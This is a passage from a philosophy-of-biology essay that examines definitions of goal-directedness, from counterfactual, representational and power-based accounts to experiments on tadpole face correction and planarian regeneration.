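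This test supports a claim about functions better than one about goals. The marble in the organ now has a function, as a stag's antlers do, but antlers have no goal. The marble still rolls downhill as before, and the animal is the one pursuing balance.

The thermostat is a harder case for Bedau. He holds that something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, independent of anyone else's. Water is good for a plant because a plant can be better or worse off. Water flowing into a bath keeps the whirlpool over the plughole going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. By this standard, nothing is good for a thermostat either, so its goal-directedness must depend on the people who want a warm room.

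Suppose the family moves out in January and leaves the heating on. The thermostat now benefits nobody, but it works as it did before, and most people would still say it is keeping the house at 20 °C. Bedau allows for this in another note, where he says an appropriate person may merely have believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. The thermostat then still has a goal, but the account of machines becomes a version of the intentional view. On that view, an identical thermostat that came together by accident would have no goal.

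Some animal behaviour is also a problem for the definition. A moth that keeps returning to a candle until it burns is persistent, but the result is bad for the moth and need not be good for anything else. Bedau could reply that steering by light normally benefits moths. This seems true, but it explains why moths have the tendency, not what this moth is heading for.

Nagel would also have objected to the word "good", since he wanted a definition in neutral terms. Bedau replies that he does not mean moral goodness, and that investigators can discover whether a plant is healthy in the same way they discover other facts. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground the norms of behaviour in a living system's maintenance of itself. But if a plant's interests are just the ends it naturally pursues, the account is circular. Bedau accepts that a theory of value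 and a theory of goals might depend on each other, but argues that both could still be informative. They may be, but the account would then not explain goals to someone who lacked the concept.

### Degrees and fields

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock take the opposite approach and count the marble as goal-directed, though Babcock writes that a ball in a bowl is "just barely" so. He thinks people deny that the ball has a goal because they understand gravity. Aristotle, who did not have Newton's laws, thought it was in the nature of stones to go down.

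The argument gives an independent reason to doubt the common verdict on the marble, so it isn't just a way of saving the definition. But it could equally support that verdict, because Newton's laws might have shown people that they had been wrong to see goals in falling stones. Babcock acknowledges that many have concluded this.

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that goal-directed things move within a larger *field* that guides them from outside. A torpedo homes in on a ship because it is inside the field of sound that the ship gives off. If a current pushes the torpedo aside, it can find its way back as long as it remains within reach of the sound. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient around its food, and certain sea turtles follow the Earth's magnetic field to the beach where they hatched. The marble's field is gravity. McShea calls guidance by a larger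 field *upper direction* and contrasts it with *lateral direction*, in which things of similar size affect each other, as when one billiard ball hits another. Lateral direction does not produce plasticity or persistence.

The contrast excludes billiard balls but little else. Any physical structure that surrounds something smaller can be a field, including the wall of a balloon and a country's economy. Babcock and McShea treat a person's desire for bread as a field that surrounds her conscious thoughts and keeps bringing them back to the bakery. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), which challenges the theory, describes it as treating all systems as by-products of their relationships to fields. Babcock and McShea claim only to offer a regularity that holds for the goal-directed things we know, not necessary and sufficient conditions.

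Babcock accepts that the difference between a falling rock and a human decision is then one of degree. A concept that applies to everything can still be useful. Everything has a temperature, for example, and temperature is useful because thermometers put things in an order that explains how those things behave. Goal-directedness could be useful in the same way if there were a good scale for it.

Babcock's rule of thumb is that a system is more goal-directed the further it can stray from its path and still return. A falling rock is the least goal-directed of his examples, followed by a ball in a bowl and then a hurricane. Mineral species, which have multiplied from about a dozen to roughly 5,000 during the Earth's history, perhaps rank higher still. The order of the first three is plausible, but the rule also implies that a marble in a bowl the size of a stadium is far more goal-directed than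 one in a teacup, although both just roll downhill. Babcock also mentions complexity, but Bedau's absurd pendulum is a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

*Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea, 2016) offers a more promising idea, that goal-directedness arises when something is partly free to wander under local influences and partly directed by a field, with neither dominating. A bacterium that keeps tumbling in random directions as it works its way towards food fits this well. A marble does not wander by itself, so it would rank low in goal-directedness in a bowl of any size. But a thermostat might also rank low, and a scale that cannot separate the two would not solve the equilibrium problem. Biologists have begun to measure persistence in living things, and their measurements may eventually provide a better scale.

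The claim that direction always comes from outside is less convincing. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another, because a gene has switched. They reply that there are two goal-directed systems: light guides the organism's movement, and a larger field within the body probably guides the switch. But the light is the same at both stages, so it cannot explain why the organism's direction changes. Similarly, engineers could build one torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship and another that steers away from the same sound. The sound carries information about where the ship is, but the torpedo's internal wiring determines whether it approaches or avoids the ship.

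## Goals that are never reached

Many goal-directed processes never reach their goals. A missile may follow a decoy, and a salmon may return to a stream that has dried up. These failures are a problem for Nagel and Braithwaite, who identified a system's goal by looking for an end state that the system reaches by different paths and despite disturbances. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised the problem in 1950, and Israel Scheffler, Douglas Ehring and Lowell Nissen later developed it. According to Tugby, Nissen called such definitions "trial and success" theories because observers attribute a goal after watching similar systems succeed.

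A few failures would cause little difficulty, because if 95 of 100 missiles of the same model hit their targets, we can work out what the other five were heading for. The difficulty is greater when success is rare or impossible. Late in the nineteenth century, scientists searched for coronium, an element they inferred from a green line in the light of the Sun's corona. But the line comes from hot iron, and coronium does not exist. No path could lead to finding it, so the search cannot have plasticity with respect to that goal.

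Negative feedback doesn't explain how someone can search for a thing that doesn't exist, such as the supposed element coronium. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point. A torpedo can follow the sound of a ship, but there is no coronium to give off a signal that could guide the search.

Barandiaran and Rama hold that teleological explanations must allow for failure, because we call behaviour faulty or mistaken but don't describe the movements of planets that way.

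### A cat at an empty mousehole

The obvious change is to drop the requirement of success, so that a process can be directed towards an end state it never reaches. But then something else has to determine which end state that is. Scheffler's example is a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We would naturally say it is trying to catch a mouse. But if someone put a bowl of cream within reach, the cat would drink it, so its behaviour so far is equally consistent with the goal of getting cream. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

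Braithwaite's variancy, the collection of outside conditions in which a system would reach its goal, does not settle which goal the cat has. If the goal is to catch a mouse, the variancy includes conditions in which a mouse comes out of the hole, and if the goal is to get cream, it includes conditions in which someone brings a bowl. Nothing in the definition favours one collection over the other.

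Tugby's *Teleology* emphasizes that the problem goes beyond a lack of evidence. Tugby's baby son sometimes cried at night without waking his parents. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and presumably there was a fact about which he wanted. But if a goal is only a pattern of outward behaviour, and his behaviour fits all three, there is no such fact.

A process can have a definite endpoint without having that endpoint as its goal. Ralph Barton Perry made this point in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) about a moving body that slows down and comes to rest. Rest stands out because it differs from motion, but that is no reason to say that the body slowed down for the sake of rest rather than any other later moment.

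On Woodfield's intentional view, the cat's goal is a mouse if it wants a mouse. Nagel could not use this answer, because he was trying to define goals without mentioning desires.

### If a mouse had appeared

Another way to distinguish the goals is to consider what the cat would have done in other circumstances. Nagel himself sometimes described goal-directed systems in this way, for example when he wrote that the kidneys would have worked differently if more water had entered the blood. Applied to the cat, the definition is:

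The cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have adapted its movements as necessary and caught it.

This is a *counterfactual* definition because it refers to something that did not happen. It doesn't use words such as "goal" or "desire", and it doesn't require a real mouse. It also seems to work for another of Scheffler's examples, a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. By this definition, the dog's goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened.

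Tugby compares this proposal with attempts to define *dispositions*, which are properties such as fragility and solubility. A sugar cube is soluble even if it never touches water, and philosophers hoped to define its solubility by saying that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. From the 1990s onwards, other philosophers produced counterexamples to such definitions. Tugby shows that critics of Nagel had already found similar counterexamples to definitions of goals. They fall into three groups:

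| Problem | Example with a disposition | Example with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The property disappears when someone tests for it | A machine cuts the power to a live wire as soon as a conductor touches it | The cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears |
| Something outside interferes | Boron rods stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium | Shadows confuse a bird of prey, so it only wounds its prey |
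| Something else produces the same result | A man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears up a dish whenever someone strikes it | The bird behaves as if it were trying to wound |

The philosopher C. B. Martin devised the wire example in 1994. The wire is live until the conductor touches it, but no current would flow through the conductor, so the counterfactual definition implies that the wire is not live. Similarly, the cat is waiting for a mouse but would abandon it for the salmon. Nissen described a similar case in 1981, in which a man wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. The dog in the cave may also change its mind if it feels freezing air when the door opens.

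In 1997, David Lewis proposed a solution for dispositions, which is roughly to ask what would happen if the thing kept the inner property responsible for its disposition for long enough. We would then suppose that the wire stays connected to the power supply, and that the cat keeps whatever inner state made it wait for the mouse.

This accounts for the salmon, but it does not determine what the goal is. If the relevant inner property is hunger, a hungry cat would catch a mouse if one appeared and drink cream if someone brought it, so hunger does not determine which of the two is the goal. If the property is the cat's desire for a mouse, the definition has become a version of the intentional view.

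Lewis's solution also fails for Alexander Bird's example of uranium. Boron rods absorb radiation and prevent a chain reaction, but they don't remove the uranium's disposition to undergo one. In Ehring's example, a bird of prey aims to kill but systematically misses and generally only wounds its prey. Tugby adds that unusual shadows cast by the prey might cause the misses. The bird keeps all its inner properties, but it would not kill the next animal it attacked. The counterfactual definition therefore wrongly implies that its goal is to wound rather than to kill.

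Further tests might reveal the bird's real goal. In better light, it might kill. It would presumably attack an already wounded animal if its goal were to kill, but would have no reason to if its goal were only to wound. Ehring's example shows that one counterfactual is not enough, but a larger set might be.

Scheffler's cat is harder to deal with. We could try to identify its goal by asking what its crouching depends on. The cat would not be at the hole if the hole had not smelled of mice, whereas cream in the kitchen makes no difference to its position. This test correctly picks out a mouse, not cream, as the goal. But the cat might also wait at a hole that smelled of mice only because someone had rubbed it with a dead one, so by this test the goal could be the smell rather than a mouse.

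### Unless something interferes

To handle the counterexamples, we could add a clause that excludes interference. Woodfield considered one on Braithwaite's behalf, which says that the behaviour would have led to the goal if there had been no obstacles. This clause requires an account of what counts as an obstacle.

We cannot list everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse, because the list would never end. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. This is also true of a sleeping cat, since being asleep would prevent it, and even of a cushion. Because the condition is true of everything, we cannot use it to identify what has a goal.

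For the dog in the cave, we could add the condition "provided that the dog's goal does not change", but this uses the word we are trying to define. "In ideal conditions" is also circular, though less openly, because ideal conditions are those in which nothing changes or frustrates the dog's goal. "In ordinary conditions" avoids the circularity if "ordinary" means "most frequent", but it gives the wrong answer for a bird that nearly always hunts among confusing shadows.

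The circularity can arise even when we understand a mechanism completely. In the earlier thermostat example, a small lamp beside the metal strip lets the room get colder while the strip stays close to its usual temperature. We can't decide whether the definition should exclude the lamp until we know the goal. If the goal is a warm room, the lamp is an obstacle and should be excluded, but if the goal is a steady temperature in the strip, the lamp is a disturbance that the system overcomes.

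To avoid such clauses, the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that something has a disposition if it would display that disposition in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. By analogy, a system's goal would be an outcome that it reaches often enough. But someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win and nearly always loses the price of the ticket. If the required proportion were low enough for winning to be a goal, losing money would be one too.

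Tugby also asks whether the dog wants to get out because it would leave if the door opened, or would leave because it wants to get out. The second seems more natural, and it makes the counterfactual a consequence of the goal. A defender of Nagel can reply that the dog's brain and muscles make the counterfactual true, just as a thermostat's wiring determines what it would do in colder weather. This is a good account of what makes counterfactuals true, but it does not explain which of them determine the goal.

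### A target on a dial

Fred Adams defended feedback theories in 1979 by proposing that a feedback system contains a representation of its target and is guided by this representation, so it needs no signals from the target itself. The position of a thermostat's dial, for example, might represent its target temperature.

If Adams's account works, it solves several problems. On this account, a thermostat set to 20 °C has the goal of 20 °C even if the boiler is broken. A working thermostat that keeps the room a degree or so below that setting also has the goal of exactly 20 °C, but regularly falls slightly short.

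Tugby objects that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything to itself. People can read the dial, but this isn't the kind of representation that Adams needs, since the thermostat would work just as well if someone scraped off the numbers. Woodfield regarded talk of representation in such machines as a metaphor. Philosophers in a tradition going back to Franz Brentano also hold that only mental states are about things. Even if a machine's states could be about things, Tugby doubts that we can explain what they are about without using teleological notions, and using them would defeat the purpose of Nagel's definition.

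The objection about minds is not decisive, because cognitive scientists use the word "representation" more broadly. They posit representations to explain how a system performs a task. These are things inside the system that stand for something else, often outside it, and they do not have to be conscious. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, applies the word to artificial systems as well as to humans and animals.

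It is harder to explain why the dial's position represents 20 °C rather than 19 °C. If it represents whatever temperature the room settles at, the thermostat can never miss its target. If it represents the temperature at which the heater would stop, it represents 20 °C, but the explanation again relies on a counterfactual about what the system would do. Adams also needs a reason to choose between the temperature on the dial and the one the thermostat maintains when the two differ, as in Bedau's example of a thermostat with a slipped dial.

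### What makes an inner state stand for a goal

Theories of content try to explain why an inner state represents one thing and not another. Nicholas Shea proposed an influential theory in 2018, based on what he calls *task functions*. An output of a system is a task function if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the output in response to a range of inputs and in a range of outside conditions.
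2. The output has contributed to its own continuation, through natural selection, learning or the survival of the organism, or else somebody designed the system to produce it.

A system does many things that we would not call successes, as when a cat chasing a mouse warms the air around it. Shea suggests that, in many central cases in cognitive science, task functions pick out the outputs that count as successes. Inner states are representations when their relations to the world, such as a correlation with the presence of a mouse, help explain how the system succeeds. These states can also be wrong, which helps explain why the system fails.

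On this theory, Scheffler's question could have an answer. Cats catch mice in many situations, and earlier catches help explain why cats still hunt. Suppose one state of the cat's brain normally occurs when a mouse is nearby and prepares the cat to pounce, while another prepares it to drink. If only the first is active at the empty hole, the cat is waiting for a mouse. Experimenters could look for such states and test whether changing them changes the cat's behavior, as researchers do when they edit goals decoded from neural networks.

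The theory does not replace Nagel's, however. Its first condition is close to plasticity, and its second brings in the history and the designers' intentions that Nagel wanted to exclude. An exact copy of the cat that came together by accident would initially meet only the first condition. It would crouch at the hole in the same way, but nothing in its brain would yet represent a mouse. Shea accepts this kind of consequence. For a thermostat, the second condition depends on its designers, so its goal would be less independent of them than Adams's account suggests.

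Shea's theory also doesn't directly explain the search for coronium. Nobody has ever found any, so no earlier success can explain why scientists' thoughts were about it. They presumably combined ideas they already had, such as the idea of an element and the idea of a green line in the spectrum. The theory deals mainly with simpler representations, so it would need a separate account of how thoughts combine.

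### Can a tadpole represent a frog?

Okasha thinks an inner representation of the goal is the best candidate for what all goal-directed processes share. His first reason is that definitions based on behaviour have not solved the problems of the marble, competing goals and failure. He allows that hypothetical behaviour might help, but thinks it is better to refer directly to what is inside the system.

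Okasha's other reason is that human behaviour is often neither plastic nor persistent. Someone may start learning the piano, find it difficult and take up painting instead. We still say that the person was trying to learn the piano, and Okasha thinks this is because the behaviour came from a mental representation of the goal. If so, defining goal-directedness by persistence leaves out some of the clearest cases.

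One way a representation could produce goal-directed behaviour is for a system to compare its actual state with a representation of the goal state, and then change its actual state to reduce the difference. Some, but not all, animal behaviour works like this. Okasha prefers this account to Mayr's program view because representation is a better-established notion than a genetic program, and because it covers deliberate human action more easily.

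Okasha's doubts begin with development and physiology. A tadpole's growth is goal-directed in this sense only if something in the tadpole represents an adult frog, and the obvious candidate is its genome. Some philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent the traits they help to produce, but this is much more controversial than the idea that brains represent the world. The kidneys may not represent the blood's normal water content either. If such cases involve no representations, he concludes, the processes that people have called goal-directed do not form a natural kind.

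We have less need to attribute a representation of the goal to the tadpole than to the cat. A cat can hunt, drink, play or look for a warm place, so we need something to determine which of these it is trying to do now. A tadpole's body has one normal course of development, and if it dies halfway through, we can identify the end state it missed from other tadpoles of the same species. So it is reasonable to require representations only where one system can pursue several goals. But "goal-directed" would then cover at least two different kinds of process, which is close to what Okasha suspected.

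### Goals as powers

Tugby draws a different conclusion from the comparison with dispositions. When counterfactual definitions faced problems, some philosophers began to treat dispositions as real properties, called *powers*, that we cannot define in other terms. A salt cube that stays dry forever has the power to dissolve, and this power is directed towards dissolving even though the cube never dissolves. The power explains why the cube would dissolve in water, so we do not need the counterfactual to define the power.

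Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a power directed towards certain effects, as an electron's charge is. But a goal-directed system's powers are also plastic and persistent, so it can bring about the same result from different starting points and despite obstacles. On this view, a system can have a goal it never reaches, because any power can fail to produce its effect. Ehring's bird, for example, has the power to kill even though shadows keep it from succeeding.

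The cat has the power to catch mice and the power to drink cream. Tugby's *Teleology* distinguishes latent powers, like those of a missile in storage, from active ones, so we can say that the cat's mouse-catching power is active and its cream-drinking power is latent. But its crouching also fits the reverse, and the theory gives us no way to tell which is correct. The theory implies that there is a fact about the cat's goal, which Scheffler could not find in Braithwaite's theory, but we still need to investigate the cat's brain or behaviour to discover it.

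Powers raise the original puzzle again, because a power can be directed towards something that never happens. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that such a power would have to point to something that doesn't exist. Tugby answers that it points to a *type* of event, such as dissolving in general, and that types exist even if they have no instances. This is a form of Platonism, the view that abstract things exist independently of the physical world. Many defenders of powers don't rely on Platonism.

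Impossible goals are harder to explain. Ehring imagines a man who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. He has a goal, but apparently not the power to achieve it. Tugby's Platonism might cover this case, since a type can exist even if the laws of nature rule out any instance. It probably does not cover goals that are logically impossible. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. Tugby allows that such cases may need a separate account based on intentions. But then powers would not explain all goals, and intentions would still be needed to explain some of the clearest examples.

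Accepting Tugby's view would, above all, mean that Nagel had to give up his reduction. Tugby holds that a description of parts, rates and connections can give evidence of a goal, but that the system's directedness is a further fact, which the description leaves out. Functions would involve this directedness too, because both men explain them as contributions to goals.

Nagel wanted explanations in biology and physics to have the same basic structure. They still would, but only because physics would become teleological too, with electrons directed towards their effects.

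The difficulty of defining goals is weak evidence that they are irreducible. Hardly anyone can define "chair" without counterexamples, but nobody concludes that being a chair is a basic feature of the world. Chemists can explain why dry salt is soluble, because they know that water molecules attract the charged particles in the salt and pull them apart. If biologists could explain the cat's waiting similarly, its goal would seem no more basic than solubility. Tugby could reply that the chemists' explanation relies on electric charge, which is itself a power. The disagreement would then be about whether charge is directed towards anything, which studying cats would not settle.

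## Tests of adaptation in living systems

Biologists can test an organism's persistence by pushing a process off course, and its plasticity by starting the process from different points or with different materials.

In 1945 the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser described newts with extra sets of chromosomes. The extra DNA made their cells larger, but the newts had fewer cells and grew to their normal size, as did their kidney tubules. Several cells side by side usually form the wall of a tubule, but Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, reports that when the cells were extremely large, they bent around on themselves to make the same structure. The newts could therefore form a tubule in two different ways, although this does not explain what keeps a tubule at its usual width.

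### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

When a tadpole of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, turns into a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. If each organ travels a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a tadpole whose eyes start in the wrong place will become a frog with misplaced eyes.

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, tested how well tadpoles cope with abnormally formed faces. They disabled a protein that pumps hydrogen ions, which changed the voltage across the embryos' cell membranes, the acidity of their tissues and the activity of their genes. The tadpoles had a wide range of facial defects, some of which disappeared over time. According to *Bioelectric networks*, the displaced organs took new paths and travelled different distances, as needed, to produce a normal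 frog face. Fixed movements could not have produced a normal face from abnormal starting positions.

Part of the correction happens while the animal is still a tadpole. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) measured this correction after deforming embryos in four ways. They exposed some to thioridazine, ethanol or the drug ICI 118,551, and injected others on one side with a molecule that hinders cartilage growth. They then examined the tadpoles between stage 45 of development, when feeding starts, and stages 49 and 50, before metamorphosis.

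| Treatment | Facial cartilage | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severely malformed | Over 60% | 13% |
| Injection against cartilage growth | Malformed | About 80% | 43% |
| Ethanol | Severely malformed | 24% | 12% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severely malformed or missing | 90–98% | 90–98% |

No more than 10 per cent of untreated tadpoles had moderate or severe malformations at any stage. The treated tadpoles still corrected their faces when a drug stopped them from making thyroid hormone, which triggers metamorphosis, so they were not just starting metamorphosis early. Pinet and colleagues think the tadpoles exposed to ICI 118,551 failed because animals of this age can reshape cartilage but cannot make missing pieces.

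This is good evidence of persistence. It is also evidence of plasticity, since faces became more normal after three kinds of damage. It is weaker evidence that a tadpole stores a single plan of a face. The researchers gave some thioridazine-treated tadpoles a second drug, pergolide, which imitates the signalling chemical dopamine. The eyes still recovered their shape, but the nostrils did not return to their normal angle. Even without pergolide, a tadpole could correct one eye and not the other. A normal face might therefore result from many local adjustments, none of which involves the face as a whole. Someone who believes in a single plan could reply that pergolide left the plan intact and only disabled one of the means of carrying it out.

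Correction also depends on more than the size of the error. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. At stage 45, the ceratohyal, one of the main cartilages that shape the face, was about equally misshapen in both groups. By stage 49, its angle was normal in the thioridazine group but had worsened in the ivermectin group. Ivermectin must have affected something besides the starting shape. It could have impaired the cells' ability to detect the error or respond to it, or whatever determines the shape the tissue approaches. Jones and colleagues found distinct patterns of nerves in the two groups and suspect that nerves take part in the repair, but the experiment does not show which of these explanations is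 correct.

### Putting a number on persistence

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed making persistence and plasticity measurable to advance the philosophical debate. Nagel's definition allows for degrees of goal-directedness but often gives no way to rank two systems.

A simple index, which is not Lee and McShea's own, shows what anyone who measures persistence has to decide. It gives the share of a deviation that has disappeared:

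persistence = 1 − (deviation at the end / deviation at the start).

Pinet and colleagues measured the shape of each eye as the ratio of its two axes. In the thioridazine group, the left eye's average ratio differed from that of untreated tadpoles by 0.20 at stage 45 and by 0.07 at stage 49, so its index is 1 − 0.07/0.20 = 0.65. For the right eye, the difference fell from 0.17 to 0.06, which also gives 0.65. The angle of the nostrils was off by more than 10 degrees at first and by less than 3 degrees later, so its index is above 0.7. The angle of the mouth became indistinguishable from normal, so its index is close to 1.

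The result depends on which feature the researcher measures and when. Cartilage in the injected tadpoles hardly changed between stages 45 and 47 but improved greatly between stages 47 and 49, so a researcher who stopped at stage 47 would have found little persistence. The choice of disturbance matters even more. After exposure to ICI 118,551, the share of tadpoles with severe malformations stayed above 90 per cent. After exposure to ivermectin, the angle of the jaw moved further from normal, so its index would be negative. The eyes of the ivermectin group looked normal at stage 45 but abnormal by stage 49. The index has no value for the eyes because their initial deviation was about zero.

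Measuring plasticity also requires choosing which disturbances to count. We could count the starting points from which tadpoles approach a normal face, but the result, three successes out of four treatments, depends partly on which treatments the researchers chose. If they had tried ten more drugs like ICI 118,551, the proportion would have been much lower. A fair average would need a list of disturbances and a weight for each, perhaps based on how often tadpoles meet them in ponds.

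Calculating the index also requires choosing an end state in advance, here the average face of untreated tadpoles, so the index cannot show that this face is the goal. A marble that returns to the bottom of its bowl scores a perfect 1, well above the score for the tadpole's eyes. These scores are useful for comparing the same feature in similar animals after similar damage, but they do not solve the equilibrium problem.

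### A flatworm that grows a second head

A more direct way to look for a stored target is to change it and see whether the system then approaches a different state, as a car does when the driver changes the set speed on its cruise control.

Planarians, a group of flatworms, are suitable for tests of adaptation because they can rebuild most of their bodies. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the rear. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy* (2017), Fallon Durant, Michael Levin and colleagues put middle pieces in octanol, an alcohol that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. After about three days, they moved the pieces to plain water. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others looked like ordinary worms.

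The octanol had also affected the worms that looked ordinary. When the researchers cut those worms again, this time in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads, as in the first round. Before the second cut, the worms had resembled untreated ones in their tissues and in the activity of important genes that distinguish front from rear, but the pattern of voltage across their cell membranes was different. In an earlier experiment, Néstor Oviedo and colleagues had found that two-headed worms grew two heads again after further cuts in plain water.

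A brief treatment had thus changed what the worms would rebuild after later injuries, but nothing suggests that it had changed their DNA sequence. The body's current shape did not determine the result either, since a worm with one head could grow two after the next cut. This is a problem for Mayr if he wants to locate the whole program for a worm's body in its DNA, though he could count the altered tissue as one of his somatic programs.

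Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, go further and describe planarian tissue as storing a memory of what to build if an injury occurs. They offer this as an example of mental representation, a term they use without implying consciousness.

The experiment supports the word "memory" better than "representation". A light switch also stays where someone leaves it and affects what happens later, but its position does not represent a lit room. The steady proportion of two-headed worms, one quarter, is also hard to reconcile with a stored plan. If the treated worms stored a plan for either one head or two, nearly all of them should have grown that number. The octanol may instead have left their tissue poised between the two outcomes. The case for a representation would be stronger if researchers could impose many different voltage patterns and get the matching body each time.

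### Goals that lead to new experiments

Levin and Resnik would speak of goals without waiting for such proof. They defend this position in a two-part article, reviewing older theories of teleology and experiments on development and regeneration in the first part, and arguing in the second that biologists need concepts from the study of minds to make the most of such experiments. On their account, a system has a goal whenever the tools of control theory or behavioural science let researchers predict and control it well. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but it puts more weight on discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made.

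Levin and Resnik accept that every living system works by chemistry, but they argue that a biologist can always find the chemistry *after* a discovery. Knowing which genes and proteins planarians have was not enough to predict that a temporary change in how their cells communicate would alter the heads they regenerated later. Levin and Resnik say researchers found such effects because they applied ideas about memory and problem-solving to tissues.

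The value of a research programme may take decades to become clear, so they also propose a quicker test that compares the effort an intervention takes with its result. Adult frogs do not normally regrow a lost leg. In one experiment they cite, a treatment during the first 24 hours set off regrowth that continued for a year and a half, without anyone specifying what each cell should do. They argue that if so little outside information produces so much ordered growth, the experimenter is probably relying on abilities the tissue already has.

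The same test places systems on a scale according to how people can influence them. A clock responds only to physical interference, a dog also responds to training, and a person may respond to an argument. Levin and Resnik want to use experiments to decide where cells and tissues belong on this scale, instead of always choosing the least mental description. They add that complicated or unpredictable behaviour is not enough, and that an experimenter has to disturb the system and show what it can do.

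Planarians illustrate what this approach might add. In water containing barium, which interferes with the movement of potassium, the worms' heads degenerate. They then grow new heads that tolerate barium, with changes in the activity of only a handful of genes. Someone who sees the worm as solving a problem will ask how its cells found those few genes among thousands. The question is useful even if the answer turns out to be an inherited, general stress response.

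The argument from effort is less convincing by itself. A dropped match can burn down a forest, which is also a large result for very little work. Levin and Resnik can exclude the fire's spread if it lacks persistence and plasticity, which they require of anything with even the lowest degree of intelligence. They say a thermostat has both and a chunk of granite has neither. But a marble in a bowl also seems to have both, and they offer no condition that would exclude it. They could reply, as Dennett did about the lectern, that treating the marble as an agent adds nothing to our predictions. The test would then be whether the description is useful, and persistence and plasticity would matter less than Levin and Resnik suggest.

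A mistaken idea can also be useful. Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, studies how researchers extend familiar organisms to new fields and finds that they start with provisional mappings, which may be incomplete, arbitrary or wrong. One group noticed similarities between the transport of a growth hormone in roots and the transport of signalling chemicals between neurons, and described the ends of root cells as "plant synapses". The comparison gave them ideas about what to look for next, whether or not roots really have synapses. A description is therefore worth trying if it leads to new experiments, but there is more reason to trust it if it keeps predicting results that rival descriptions miss.

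### Giving a part the goal of the whole

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish between whether it is useful to describe something as having a goal and whether it has one. "The heart is for pumping blood" is useful shorthand for an account that would otherwise fill a book, but its usefulness does not show that the heart has a goal.

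One proposed thought experiment for identifying what might have goals is to move an entity from its place to a random spot in its normal biological surroundings. If it can maintain itself there and, where applicable, reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. If it survives only in one particular position within a larger system, any goal more plausibly belongs to that system.

| Entity | What happens after the move | Candidate? |
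|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell generally does not copy it | No |
| Stretch of DNA that encodes the proteins for copying itself | It can spread within the genome | Yes |
| Typical body cell | It survives for a time and may divide | Often |
| Heart | It fails unless a surgeon reconnects it | No |
| Animal or plant | It lives and may reproduce | Usually |
| Honeybee colony | It continues to grow and divide | Yes |

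Something that passes the test is teleological only in a *weak* sense. Its behaviour can look directed at a higher level, but physics and chemistry could in principle explain all of it. *Strong* teleology would involve something that only a goal could explain, even in principle, and Bourrat and Barron exclude this from biology. Levin and Resnik also reject minds irreducible to physics, so they disagree with Bourrat and Barron less about metaphysics than about how freely biologists should attribute goals.

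The accounts disagree more sharply about parts. Bourrat and Barron warn against the fallacy of giving a part a goal that belongs only to the whole. Saying that a displaced eye is trying to produce a normal frog face would be an example. The eye cannot live alone, and nothing in the tadpole experiments indicates that it has any information about the whole face. Levin and Resnik can instead attribute the goal of producing a normal face to the collective of cells, since they hold that a collective can have goals its members lack. They would then need evidence that the cells work as one unit, and the fact that pergolide affects the nostrils but not the eyes is a reason to doubt this. A piece of planarian, by contrast, can survive alone and rebuild a worm, so it passes the test even though it was recently part of an animal.

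Careless attributions of purpose have misled biologists before. Researchers once overlooked how much worker bees collectively control their queen, because they thought a worker's role was to serve her and raise her offspring. In the 1960s, critics similarly objected to explanations that animals act for the good of their species, because these left out what happens to individuals.

The test depends on what counts as normal surroundings, as Bourrat and Barron admit. An adult tapeworm lives in its host's intestine and would do badly almost anywhere else in the body, so it passes if its surroundings are the intestine but fails if they are the whole host. Someone could try to make a kidney pass in the same way, by defining its surroundings very narrowly. The reply must be that a tapeworm can settle at many places in the intestine, whereas a kidney needs particular connections to blood vessels,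 which is a real difference but one of degree.

The test also does not determine which goal a candidate has. A cheetah can have the goal of catching prey over minutes and of producing offspring over years, so Bourrat and Barron consider only survival and reproduction. Under this restriction, a normal face could at most be a means to a tadpole's goal.

### Continued existence as the goal

In the *organizational account* of the philosophers Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and their colleagues, a living system's goal is its own continued existence, because its parts maintain one another.

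The central concept is *closure of constraints*. A constraint is a part that directs a process without being used up by it, as blood vessels direct the flow of blood. The heart drives that flow, and the lungs supply the blood with oxygen. The heart, lungs and vessels all consist of cells that soon die without this oxygen. Closure means that each part helps maintain the conditions the others need. The function of a part is what it contributes to this mutual maintenance.

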